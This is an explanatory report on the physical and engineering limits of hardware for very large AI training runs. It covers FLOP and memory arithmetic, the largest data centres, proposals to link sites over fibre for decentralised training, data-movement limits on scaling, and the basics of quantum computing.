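# Data-centre networks and quantum computers as hardware for a superintelligent AI: the physical and engineering limits

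## What a very large AI system asks of its hardware

The largest AI systems run in data centres, buildings full of chips made for the arithmetic of neural networks, and developers have improved these systems largely by increasing the amount of computation they use. Physics and engineering partly determine how far this can go. A site can draw only so much electricity, data takes time to travel between chips and between cities, and a chip can read its memory only so fast. These limits affect whether anyone could build a superintelligent system, meaning an AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, whether it runs as one model or as many copies. If such a system needed more machines than one building can hold or power, its builders would have to connect several sites, and engineers disagree about how well that would work. Some researchers also hope that quantum computers, which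 store and process information differently, would ease these limits.

"Superintelligent" describes a system's performance and doesn't determine how much hardware it needs. Nobody knows how many chips such a system would take, and the number isn't fixed, because a better training method can get the same ability from less hardware. But one can assume a size and work out what follows.

### Training and inference

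A model's parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers that make it up. A training run is the computation that sets them, and it often takes months on many chips at once. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying and adding numbers with a fractional part. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and FLOP/s is the rate at which a machine performs them.

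A rule of thumb gives the cost of each. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so inference costs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training also has to work out how a small change to each parameter would have changed the model's error. That backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, which makes 6 FLOP in all. A model with 1 trillion parameters therefore needs about 2 trillion FLOP to write a token and 6 trillion to learn from one. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token, and then only that fraction counts.)

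In a training run all the chips work on the same set of parameters, so they have to keep exchanging results. Inference is much easier to divide up. A company can run thousands of copies of a finished model, each on its own handful of chips, and the copies need not exchange anything to answer different users. However, a good part of a modern training run is itself inference. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, distinguishes pretraining, from which a model learns the patterns of text, from reinforcement learning, a second stage that teaches it to solve science problems or write code. In the second stage the model writes attempts at a task and the training software scores them.

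### One training step

In each training step, the model processes a batch of text and the machine then slightly adjusts every parameter. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters and trains on batches of 30 million tokens, using 100,000 accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as GPUs and TPUs. These are round numbers for easy arithmetic, not an estimate of what superintelligence needs. Each step takes 6 × 10¹² × 3 × 10⁷ = 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Going by *Colossus 2* (2026), a page about one large site from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, a chip of Nvidia's current Blackwell generation peaks at about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. All 100,000 chips together therefore peak at about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Real machines fall well short of their peak, and the share of it that does useful work is called utilisation. Assuming 40% utilisation,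 each step takes about 0.9 seconds.

The chips must hold the model's parameters in memory before they can start computing. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on how training turns text into network traffic, calculates the memory required as the number of parameters times the bytes per value. At two bytes each, 1 trillion parameters fill 2 terabytes. The gradients, which give the direction and size of each parameter's adjustment, fill another 2. The usual training method also keeps running averages and a high-precision copy of the parameters, bringing the total to about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes. The newest Blackwell chips hold 288 gigabytes each, so one copy of the model needs at least 56 chips, not counting intermediate results, and engineers would spread it over many more. If each copy occupies 1,000 chips, the machine holds 100 copies.

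Each chip now reads its parameters from memory, layer by layer, and multiplies them with the numbers that represent the text. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read data from its own memory, is 8 terabytes per second. It can perform 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 600 for every byte it reads. If a parameter takes up one byte during the multiplication, the chip has to use each parameter it reads on about 300 tokens to keep its arithmetic units busy. Training can do this because it processes thousands of tokens at once, but a model writing an answer produces its tokens one after another, so memory bandwidth limits how fast it can write.

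Each layer outputs a block of numbers called activations, which often has to be sent to a different chip. Avesani and colleagues give the block's size in bytes as *B* × *T* × *d* × *s*, where *B* is the number of text sequences, *T* is the number of tokens in each sequence, *d* is the number of numbers that represent each token, and *s* is the number of bytes per number. For a single sequence of 8,192 tokens, in a model that uses 16,384 numbers per token and two bytes per number, the block is 268 megabytes. A block of this size is sent each time the work moves from one group of layers to the next, and a similar block is sent in the opposite direction during the backward pass.

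By the end of the step, the 100 copies have processed different text and computed different gradients, which they must average before any copy can update its parameters. They do this with an all-reduce, an operation that adds up the lists of numbers from all participants and gives each participant the total. In the common ring version, the chips pass pieces of the list around a circle. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report on training a model over the public internet, points out that each participant's link then carries roughly twice the size of the list. A chip in the example handles 1 billion parameters, so it has 2 gigabytes of gradients and sends about 4. This takes 0.04 seconds over a link of 100 gigabytes per second, a small part of the step, but 40 seconds over a link a thousand times slower, which leaves the chips waiting nearly all the time.

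### Ways of splitting the work

The 100 copies are an example of data parallelism, in which copies of a model process different data and then combine their updates, usually with one all-reduce per step. This is the easiest way to use more chips, but its benefit is limited. A bigger batch gives a more accurate update, but past the critical batch size the extra accuracy hardly speeds up training.

The other methods divide the model. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside a layer, so that several chips each do part of the same multiplication. The chips must combine their partial results in every layer, many times per step, which puts more traffic on the links than any other method does. Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips, and each chip passes its activations to the next. Later chips sit idle until the first work reaches them, so engineers feed the batch through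 in many small portions. In mixture-of-experts models, layers contain many alternative blocks ("experts") and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. Expert parallelism places the experts on different chips, so any chip may have to send tokens to any other.

Large runs combine these methods. Avraham and colleagues describe how engineers fit them to the network by putting the heaviest traffic on the fastest links. Tensor parallelism stays inside a node, a small group of chips with very fast direct connections. Pipeline stages span several nodes, and data parallelism covers the rest of the cluster. The right mix depends on the hardware. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, using tensor, pipeline and data parallelism plus a method that splits long texts. The Chinese company DeepSeek had chips with slower links inside each node, and for its V3 model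 it dropped tensor parallelism and spread the experts 64 ways.

The chips normally do all of this in lockstep, so a step can't finish until the slowest chip has, and one broken chip stops the run. Avraham and colleagues cite 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days for the Llama 3 run, about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a machine with 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Low-communication training relaxes the lockstep by letting sites work alone for many steps and exchange updates rarely or in compressed form.

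### How fast data moves

Interconnect means the links that carry data between chips, racks, buildings or sites. Besides its bandwidth, each link has a latency, which is the delay before a message arrives, however small the message. An operator can always spend more on cable to increase bandwidth, but spending does much less to reduce latency. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so fibre adds about 5 microseconds of delay per kilometre, whatever equipment is at its ends.

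| Link | Bandwidth | Latency |
|---|---|---|
| Chip to its own memory | 8 terabytes/s per chip | under 1 microsecond |
| Chip to chip within a rack | 0.9 terabytes/s per chip, each way | about 1 microsecond |
| Rack to rack within a building | 0.1 terabytes/s per chip, each way | a few microseconds |
| Fibre between sites | about 5 terabytes/s per pair of fibres, shared by the whole site | 0.5 milliseconds one way at 100 km, 5 milliseconds at 1,000 km |
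| Home internet connection | hundreds of megabits/s, or tens of megabytes/s | tens to hundreds of milliseconds, round trip |

The bandwidths in the first three rows are Nvidia's specifications for the GB300, the Blackwell product that fills much of the largest site now running. Rubin, the next generation, has nearly three times the specified memory bandwidth and twice the speed within a rack. The fibre figure is based on 96 wavelengths of light, each carrying 400 gigabits per second. The home internet figures come from Avraham and colleagues.

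The bandwidth in the fibre row has to be shared among all the chips. If 500,000 chips share 5 terabytes per second, each gets 10 megabytes per second, which is no faster than a home connection and a ten-thousandth of what it has inside the building. An operator can close much of that gap by using hundreds of fibre pairs, and this is where the dispute over linking sites begins.

### The largest sites and training runs

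The largest AI site in operation is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's latest estimate, based on imagery from October 28, 2026, is that its computers can draw 1,246 megawatts, or about 1,680 megawatts with cooling (Winer, 2026, *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI*). A year earlier, the figure for the computers alone was 239 megawatts. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, is next with 1,037 megawatts, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824.

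Epoch AI expresses computing power as the number of H100 chips that would provide it. Its October estimate for Colossus 2 is 1.475 million H100-equivalents, but the actual chips are newer and fewer. In June, when the estimate was 1.112 million, Epoch AI counted about 110,000 GB200 and 330,000 GB300 processors, or one chip for every 2.5 H100-equivalents. At the same ratio, the October figure corresponds to about 580,000 chips. According to the Chinese portal 凤凰网's *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026), Elon Musk gave a similar number in September, saying that the site was running 550,000. The article also says that three more batches of 220,000 are on the way and that the year-end total will be 660,000. These figures don't add up, so the article is weak support for the estimate.

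These figures are approximate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts about 80% of its power estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2 the range is about 890 to 1,740 megawatts, and New Carlisle could well be the larger of the two. The estimates are also for capacity, and Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of that, because chips sit idle or need maintenance.

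A "site" is also not necessarily one machine. Epoch groups together buildings that share an owner or operator and are less than about 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network connects them. Several companies, including Anthropic, use Colossus 2. The 96 sites that Epoch tracks have 15.1 gigawatts of IT power in total, and the largest has only about a twelfth of that.

The largest known training run produced OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Our World in Data, which republishes Epoch AI's database of AI models, puts it at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The previous record, for xAI's Grok 4, was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch's estimate. These figures are much less certain than those for power. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch grades its entries by the quality of the evidence, with a 90% interval of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 either way. Even with the best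 grade, Astra's interval would run from about 3 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no figure, so a larger run may well exist.

Compute is also only a rough guide to ability. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cites a statement in Kaplan's article that most of Anthropic's frontier models have used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about a ninth of the Astra estimate. Vladimir Nesov replies that the claim covers only "most" of the year's Claude models, so the strongest may have used more. Still, some of the models within that limit advanced the frontier when they were released.

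At 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, Colossus 2 could repeat the Astra run in about nine days. A run a hundred times larger would take it two and a half years. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and at that pace such a run is less than three years away. The record for computing capacity at one site doubles every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but the plans for the next few years are more modest than that trend. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, two and a half times what Colossus 2 has now. The larger run would take Hyperion a year, and developers who wanted it sooner would need a bigger site or several sites at once.

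### Qubits

Quantum computers store information in qubits. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a superposition of the two, written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are complex numbers with |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measurement ends the superposition and gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². A full description of *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ complex numbers, but measuring them all yields only *n* ordinary bits. A quantum algorithm therefore helps only when it can make the wrong answers cancel out before the measurement. Heat, stray fields and imperfect control also disturb qubits. A good physical qubit might go wrong once in a thousand operations, while a useful calculation can need billions. Error correction spreads the state of one qubit over many physical qubits, often hundreds or thousands, to form a more dependable logical qubit. It repeatedly measures comparisons between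 the physical qubits, which reveals errors without revealing the state itself and so destroying it. Getting ordinary data into the machine is also difficult, and a number of algorithms assume a QRAM, a proposed memory that a quantum computer could read at many addresses in superposition.

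## The view that linked data centres can keep AI growing

If no single place can supply enough electricity for a training run, a developer could put the chips in several places and connect them with fibre. People who expect this to work think a power shortage will affect where companies build but won't slow AI much. The fullest case for this view is Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025), which works through a 10-gigawatt training run using 2025 hardware at 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre. Including cooling, the run would need about six times as much power as Colossus 2 can draw.

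Epoch AI placed the sites next to gas power plants with spare capacity. This ranges from about 300 to 800 megawatts per plant and totals just over 10 gigawatts across all 23. Epoch doesn't expect these particular plants to be available, but takes them as a sign of the amount of power that companies could find if they looked for it in smaller portions.

The sites would train one model in full synchrony, using data parallelism with one complete copy of the model per site. No site updates its copy until it has the sum of all 23 sites' gradients. One enormous building would have computed the same sum, so the model should learn just as well, and the only loss is the time that chips spend waiting. (Epoch leaves out low-communication training, which would shorten the wait.)

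### The arithmetic

Ten gigawatts would power about 51,000 racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips, at 196 kilowatts per rack with cooling. A rack holds 72 chips, so the run would use 3.7 million, with a combined peak of about 2 × 10²² FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. At the 30% utilisation Epoch AI assumes, which is in line with past runs, the chips would perform about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, roughly fifty times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

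Epoch imagines using this compute to train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for any one token. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, the compute is enough for 2,000 trillion tokens. Each update would use a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, Epoch's estimate of the critical batch size for a run this long. The run would therefore need about 1.8 million updates, and each could take only 4.8 seconds if training is to finish in 100 days.

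Epoch limits the time spent exchanging gradients to 5% of the time spent computing, or about a quarter of a second. Even if the chips did no computing during the exchange, a 100-day run would then take 105 days.

Part of that quarter-second is delay. At 5 microseconds per kilometre, going round the ring takes 24 milliseconds, and the switches at all 23 sites add less than one millisecond in total. The rest is transmission time. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients of 72 trillion parameters come to about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 10¹⁵ bits). If the all-reduce runs around the ring in both directions at once, each link carries about 1.15 petabits in each direction. This takes 190 milliseconds at 6 petabits per second, so the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds.

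Six petabits per second is six times the planned capacity of a cable between France and the United States described in *Inside Petal* (Rivera Hartling, Pecci and Mitchell, 2026). That cable will carry 1 petabit per second, twice as much as today's best cables at that distance, and it won't enter service until 2029. But a trench on land has room for far more fibre than a cable on the ocean floor, and Epoch's links need only about 120 fibre pairs. Meta already designs for 16 to 48 petabits per second between a pair of its data-centre regions, according to its *Building Prometheus* (2026).

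The chips could also send enough data to fill such a link. The smallest of the 23 sites would have about 1,530 racks, with a combined network port capacity of 44 petabits per second. The links to its two neighbours would use 12 petabits per second of that.

### What the network would cost

Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million. Burying cable costs about $53,000 per kilometre, and the fibre and its casing add $6,700. That comes to roughly $290 million for the ring, and switches for all the sites add about $120 million. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the racks about $150 billion, so the network would be less than 0.2% of the total cost.

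This estimate is probably too low. It leaves out transceivers, the devices that turn electrical signals into light and back. A link of 6 petabits per second needs 7,500 wavelengths at 800 gigabits each, with a transceiver at either end, so the 23 links would need 345,000 transceivers. Epoch also puts all the amplifiers along the route at under $5 million. If each of the 240 strands needs one every 80 kilometres or so, that is about 14,000 amplifiers at around $350 each, but real ones cost thousands. If a transceiver costs $10,000 and an amplifier $20,000, the network would cost about $4 billion. That is ten times Epoch's figure but still less than 2% of the cost of the buildings and racks, so the conclusion still holds.

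### Which assumptions matter

Batch size matters much more than the price of fibre. The table below changes one of Epoch AI's assumptions at a time and shows the time spent exchanging data as a share of computing time, assuming the two don't overlap.

| Case | Computing per update | Exchange | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's design | 4.8 s | 0.22 s | 4.5% |
| Batch of 63 million tokens instead of 1.1 billion | 0.27 s | 0.22 s | 79% |
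| 29 parameters in total for each active one, instead of 18 | 4.8 s | 0.33 s | 7% |
| 20 training tokens per active parameter, instead of 500 | 10.6 s | 0.98 s | 9% |
| Links of 1 petabit/s instead of 6 | 4.8 s | 1.18 s | 25% |
| Links of 16 petabits/s | 4.8 s | 0.10 s | 2% |

The batch of 63 million tokens is the largest DeepSeek used for V3. With batches that small, the machine would have to make about 32 million updates, and the exchanges would take nearly as long as the computing. Faster links would help, but the 24 milliseconds of delay alone would still add 9%. Epoch gets to 1.1 billion by extrapolating a finding by Bergsma and colleagues that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens. Nobody has tested this on a run of 2,000 trillion tokens. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a study of training across buildings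 at Meta, puts the critical batch size of recent large models at tens of millions of tokens, though those models were trained on far less data.

The model's size and sparsity make less difference. Sites have to exchange gradients for all of a model's parameters, including those that are inactive for most of the computing, so a sparser model means more traffic for the same work. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active. At that ratio of 29, the share rises only to 7%. The row with 20 tokens per active parameter follows the usual rule for getting the best model from a fixed training budget. It gives a model five times larger, with 360 trillion parameters, but each update also takes longer to compute.

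Other assumptions make the design look worse than it would be. The gradients of a model's last layers are ready first, and the sites can start sending them while the chips are still working on the earlier layers. The backward pass takes about two-thirds of the 4.8 seconds, so most of a 220-millisecond exchange could happen during that pass. Epoch also assumes that the entire run is pretraining. In practice, much of the computing would go into reinforcement learning and generating training data, which separate sites can do with little communication.

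### What companies have measured

In the closest thing to a direct test, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs, first in one data centre in Chicago and then with half of the GPUs in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away. A message took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip. Each site first added up its own gradients, so only the totals had to travel between the sites, and the software sent these in pieces while the GPUs were computing. Training across both sites ran at over 96% of the single-site speed, and utilisation fell from 51% to 49%.

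The delay in this test was almost the same as on Epoch AI's ring, so the test is good evidence that 24 milliseconds would be tolerable. It is weaker evidence about bandwidth, because the model was dense, meaning that it used every parameter for every token. A dense model produces much less traffic per unit of computing than one that uses only one in 18 parameters for each token. The test also had only two sites and about 1/1,200 as many chips as Epoch's design.

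Google has trained its main models this way for years, but probably over shorter distances. According to SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training*, Google spread Gemini 1 Ultra over several data centres. Google's report on *Gemini 2.5* describes synchronous data-parallel training on several pods of 8,960 chips each, "distributed across multiple datacenters". Epoch AI suspects that these data centres were two to four neighbouring buildings.

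Meta has published the most detail. Li and colleagues report that since Llama 4 the company has run training jobs on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings, using data parallelism between buildings and all other forms of parallelism within them. About 11% of the traffic crosses between buildings, over links with between a third and an eighth of the bandwidth available within a building. By the same measure, the sites on Epoch's ring would have between about a quarter and a tenth, so most of them would be within the range Meta has already used. The distances are not comparable, though, because 99% of messages between Meta's buildings arrived within 85 microseconds, in which time a signal can travel through at most 17 kilometres of fibre.

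Li and colleagues tested longer distances by putting up to 500 kilometres of spooled fibre between two clusters of GPUs. Transfer times grew in proportion to the distance, except that large all-reduces needed tuning by hand beyond 100 kilometres. In their simulation of a 100,000-GPU job, raising the delay between buildings from 50 to 1,000 microseconds made each training step take 7% longer. The longer delay is equivalent to 200 kilometres of fibre, which is close to the average distance between Epoch's sites.

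The same change reduced performance by 30% when the simulated network also lost 0.02% of its packets, the small units in which networks send data. The sender finds out about a lost packet only after a round trip, so each loss delays the exchange more on a longer link. Epoch assumes, in a footnote to its design, that fibre garbles fewer than one bit in 10¹⁵ and that a link would have to resend about one packet per exchange. At a loss rate of 0.02%, with packets of 4 kilobytes, it would have to resend nearly 7 million. Li and colleagues observed that Meta's links between regions lose packets more than 20 times as often as the network inside a building, so a builder can't assume a clean link but can engineer for one. *GeoPipe* (2025) describes a small test, with 64 Huawei chips at three data centres and 120 kilometres of fibre, on an optical network built to lose no packets.

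Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, is the largest machine of this kind that Meta has described. In *Inside Prometheus*, Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) report that the first phase is complete and that Meta used it to train its Muse Wonder models. The machine now has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings, and Meta plans to expand it to about a million, all working in sync. Goodput, roughly the share of a run's time spent on useful progress, was above 85% in pretraining and above 90% in reinforcement learning. These figures are good for a machine of this size, and they are evidence that buildings on one campus can be linked, but they are only indirect evidence that data centres in different cities can be.

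### What companies have announced

In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had connected its new Fairwater data centre in Atlanta to another in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. In *Infinite scale* (2025), Microsoft calls the connection an AI WAN (wide area network) and says it is needed because large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the company promises that sites in different states will together train models in weeks instead of months. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, acknowledges in the same article that this is new, saying that "nobody's really run into that problem yet".

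Neither announcement gives a measured speed for a training run over both sites. ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026) reports that Microsoft finished the Wisconsin data centre only in June 2026, seven months after it announced the link. The engineer Glenn Lockwood notes that Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1, the base model for MAI-Thinking-1, on 8,192 GPUs in one cluster at one site. That run, Microsoft's best-documented, is not evidence for or against the network, because it didn't use the network and was small enough to fit comfortably in one building.

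Google Cloud advertises a network called Virgo that can connect 134,000 of Google's TPU chips in one data centre, and more than a million across several sites, "into a training cluster". This describes what the equipment can do, and a customer would still have to train a model on it. Meta also wants to connect data centres beyond New Albany. Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* reports a plan to link regions hundreds of kilometres apart, and *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, October 2026) describes the backbones that Meta has built for such distances. The new switches in these backbones handle 102.4 terabits per second, twice as much as the model that Epoch AI priced.

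A smaller company, WhiteFiber, has tested a link between two data centres 83 kilometres apart, though not a training run over it. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a measured bandwidth of 111.2 terabits per second and a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. Light in fibre takes 0.83 milliseconds to make that trip, so the delay can hardly be reduced further. The commercial version should deliver 136 terabits per second over 12 strands, or at most about 23 per pair, less than half of the 51 that Epoch assumes. At WhiteFiber's rate, Epoch's links would need about 265 pairs of fibre instead of 120. The extra fibre would cost around $40 million for the ring, plus more amplifiers, so the lower rate per pair hardly matters. But the whole WhiteFiber link has only about a fortieth of the bandwidth in Epoch's design, and nobody has yet reported training a model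 over anything like 6 petabits per second between distant cities.

### Permits, failures and complexity

Epoch AI raises several objections to its own design. A developer would need cable permits in many states and building permits at 23 sites with different rules. Some of the cable is already in the ground, which would reduce the work. Microsoft built part of its network from fibre it had bought years earlier, and WhiteFiber uses existing strands from the cable company Zayo. But getting enough fibre would still be difficult. Microsoft installed 120,000 "fiber miles" (about 190,000 kilometres) in a year. If that figure counts each strand separately, as is usual in telecoms, Epoch's ring, with 240 strands along its whole route, would need six times as much.

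Any link between sites can also fail. A single cut need not stop the run, because the ring would become a line, and the sites could add up their gradients towards the middle and send the total back out. Each remaining link would carry about as much data as before, so the exchange would take about as long. Losing a whole site would remove on average 4% of the chips, and the other 22 sites would still have complete copies of the model. The training software would have to handle a cut link or a lost site without a restart. Two cuts at once would split the ring into two separate groups of sites.

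Chips cause much more trouble than cables. Lee and colleagues report one interruption for every 47,000 GPU-hours in the Muse Wonder runs, since improved to one for every 54,000. At the better rate, a machine with 3.7 million chips would be interrupted every 53 seconds, or about every eleven updates. Long-distance links can't have caused the interruptions at Prometheus, which is all in one place, so a 10-gigawatt campus would have the same problem. Meta deals with failures partly by keeping spares. *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (ServerNews, 2026), citing The Register, reports that more than 11% of the accelerators in Prometheus have failed or are idle as replacements. The same share of Epoch's racks would cost about $16 billion, four times even the corrected price of the network.

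Linking distant data centres makes the network more complex. Li and colleagues found that one common way of spreading traffic, which scatters packets over many routes, works well between nearby buildings but can fail over long distances. A network card can track only 512 such packets at a time on each connection. With a delay of 1 millisecond, that limits the connection to 16 gigabits per second, however much fibre the owner has. To go faster, engineers have to open more connections or route the traffic differently.

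The best way to divide the model changes too. For dense models, Li and colleagues mostly got the best results with data parallelism between buildings, as in Epoch's design. But in a test of a mixture-of-experts model on 128 GPUs, with 128 experts per layer and links at a sixteenth of full bandwidth, pipeline parallelism between buildings was 49% faster. Epoch's model is also a mixture of experts, so data parallelism may not be the best choice for it if the links have less bandwidth than planned. Li and colleagues also wrote a program to search for good settings, and in simulations of the 100,000-GPU job it beat the engineers' choices by 1% to 8%. A company with Meta's experience therefore seems to lose little by tuning such a system by hand, at least over the delays simulated.

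A single campus isn't simple to build either. To build an earlier cluster of 129,000 GPUs, Meta emptied five adjacent working data centres, dug trenches for fibre and designed robots to move the racks, according to Converge Digest.

Still, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer one large campus whenever they can get the power for it. Building in one place avoids most of the trouble with permits and software. It is also safer if training methods change, because a single campus can run any method that works between distant sites, as well as new methods that might need too much communication to be split between them. Epoch therefore expects developers to take as much power as they can at each site and to link sites only when they have to, probably at scales above 10 gigawatts, with individual sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts. The need to link sites may come later still, because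 the data-centre company Crusoe says that its 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming could grow to 10 gigawatts, which would be enough for the whole of Epoch's run.

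## The view that moving data limits a single training run

Even if one campus could power 3.7 million chips, all of them would have to work on the same model, each doing a tiny share of every calculation. Some researchers expect that the chips would spend much of their time waiting for data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) make the most detailed case for this in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*. Erdil worked at Epoch AI, which published both this analysis and the one describing the 23-site run, so the two don't come from opposing groups.

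### Why more chips eventually stop helping

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a summary of the paper, notes that training runs rarely exceed six months, because a longer one would produce a model that is already out of date. The paper assumes a three-month run.

Within that time the updates have to happen one after another, since each starts from the parameters that the previous one produced. During each update, the text also passes through the model's layers in order, and the backward pass returns through them in reverse. Extra chips can divide the work inside a layer or process more text at once, but they can't run the layers out of order.

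Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simplify each layer to two matrix multiplications, so a model with *L* layers does 2*L* of them in sequence in the forward pass and 2*L* in the backward pass. Each multiplication takes some minimum time, however little work a chip has to do. They measured this at about 4.5 microseconds on an Nvidia A100, an older chip. They allow about the same time for passing the result to other chips, for a total of 9 microseconds. An update of a 100-layer model therefore takes at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds.

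The number of updates is the number of training tokens divided by the batch size, *B*. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with *N* parameters needs 20*N*/*B* updates. If the run lasts *t* seconds and each multiplication takes at least *τ* seconds, all the updates fit into the run only if

*N* ≤ *t* × *B* / (80 × *L* × *τ*)

With a three-month training run, batches of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, the largest possible model has about 440 trillion parameters (*N*). Training it takes 6 × *N* × 20*N*, or about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, a limit called the latency wall. The formula does not include the number of chips, so buying more would not help a developer who has reached the wall.

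Data movement becomes a problem well before that, because splitting a matrix multiplication into smaller pieces reduces the arithmetic in each piece faster than it reduces the data. Multiplying two square matrices with *d* numbers on a side takes about 2*d*³ operations, but the chip reads and writes only about 3*d*² numbers. Halving *d* leaves an eighth of the arithmetic and a quarter of the data. By the paper's estimate, an H100 needs matrices about 900 numbers on a side to keep its arithmetic units busy in 8-bit calculations. If the matrices are much smaller, the units sit idle while data moves to and from memory. The links between chips are slower than memory, so they require even larger matrices.

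When bandwidth is the bottleneck, adding chips still speeds up training, but less than proportionally. Utilisation falls roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so eight times as many chips might do the work only four times as fast. When delay is the bottleneck, utilisation falls in proportion to the number of chips, so adding more doesn't speed up training.

### The two thresholds

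Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a program to find where utilisation starts to fall. It tries every way of dividing a model among a given number of chips and picks the fastest. They consider scaling to have broken down once utilisation drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. For a dense model on H100s in groups of eight, this happens at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a three-month run. The simulated runs become impossible at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. They round these thresholds to 10²⁸ and 10³¹ in the paper's abstract, while Epoch AI's summary gives the unrounded figures.

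A simpler version of the calculation illustrates the first threshold. About 2.4 million H100s train a model with 13 trillion parameters, updating it every eighth of a second. Each batch has 4 million tokens, which is fewer than two per chip. Beyond this point a developer can still train larger models, but has to pay for chips that are idle more of the time.

Faster chips don't necessarily raise the threshold. For the older A100 it is slightly higher, at 3 × 10²⁸, because Nvidia increased the H100's arithmetic speed more than its bandwidth. The paper also tests hardware that doesn't exist and different assumptions about batch size:

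| Case (dense model, three months) | Utilisation starts to fall at |
|---|---|
| H100s in groups of eight | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Any number of H100s linked as fast as a group of eight | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both of these improvements | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Existing H100s, batch growing with about the square root of the data | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Existing H100s, batch growing with about the cube root of compute | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

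The square-root case is from Epoch AI's summary. Better links or shorter delays help only modestly on their own, and larger batches can help more than either.

These estimates are rough because both thresholds depend on the square of several uncertain numbers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say their simple formulas could be off by one or two orders of magnitude. The estimates also assume that no chip ever fails. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Epoch AI separately estimated the wall at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP, assuming runs of up to nine months, larger batches and longer delays. That analysis has much in common with the paper, so its agreement only mildly supports the paper's estimate.

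Cost could limit a training run before data movement does. At 2024 rental prices for H100s, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

### How large a batch can be

Both thresholds grow with the square of *B*/*L*, the batch size divided by the number of layers. Using batches ten times larger in a model of the same depth would raise each threshold a hundredfold. How much developers can increase the batch size depends on the critical batch size.

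Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, define it by comparing runs that reach the same loss, a measure of the model's error in predicting text. Doubling a small batch halves the number of updates, and the total amount of text stays the same. With larger batches, the examples increasingly repeat the same information about how to change the parameters, so the run needs more text. Two equations describe the trade-off:

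*D* = *D*min × (1 + *B*/*B*crit)

*S* = *S*min × (1 + *B*crit/*B*)

*D* is the number of tokens and *S* the number of updates. *D*min is the fewest tokens that could reach the target, using very small batches, and *S*min is the fewest updates that could reach it, using very large ones. At the critical batch size, the run needs twice both minimums. At five times that size, it needs six times the minimum number of tokens, and the number of updates falls only from 2 to 1.2 times the minimum.

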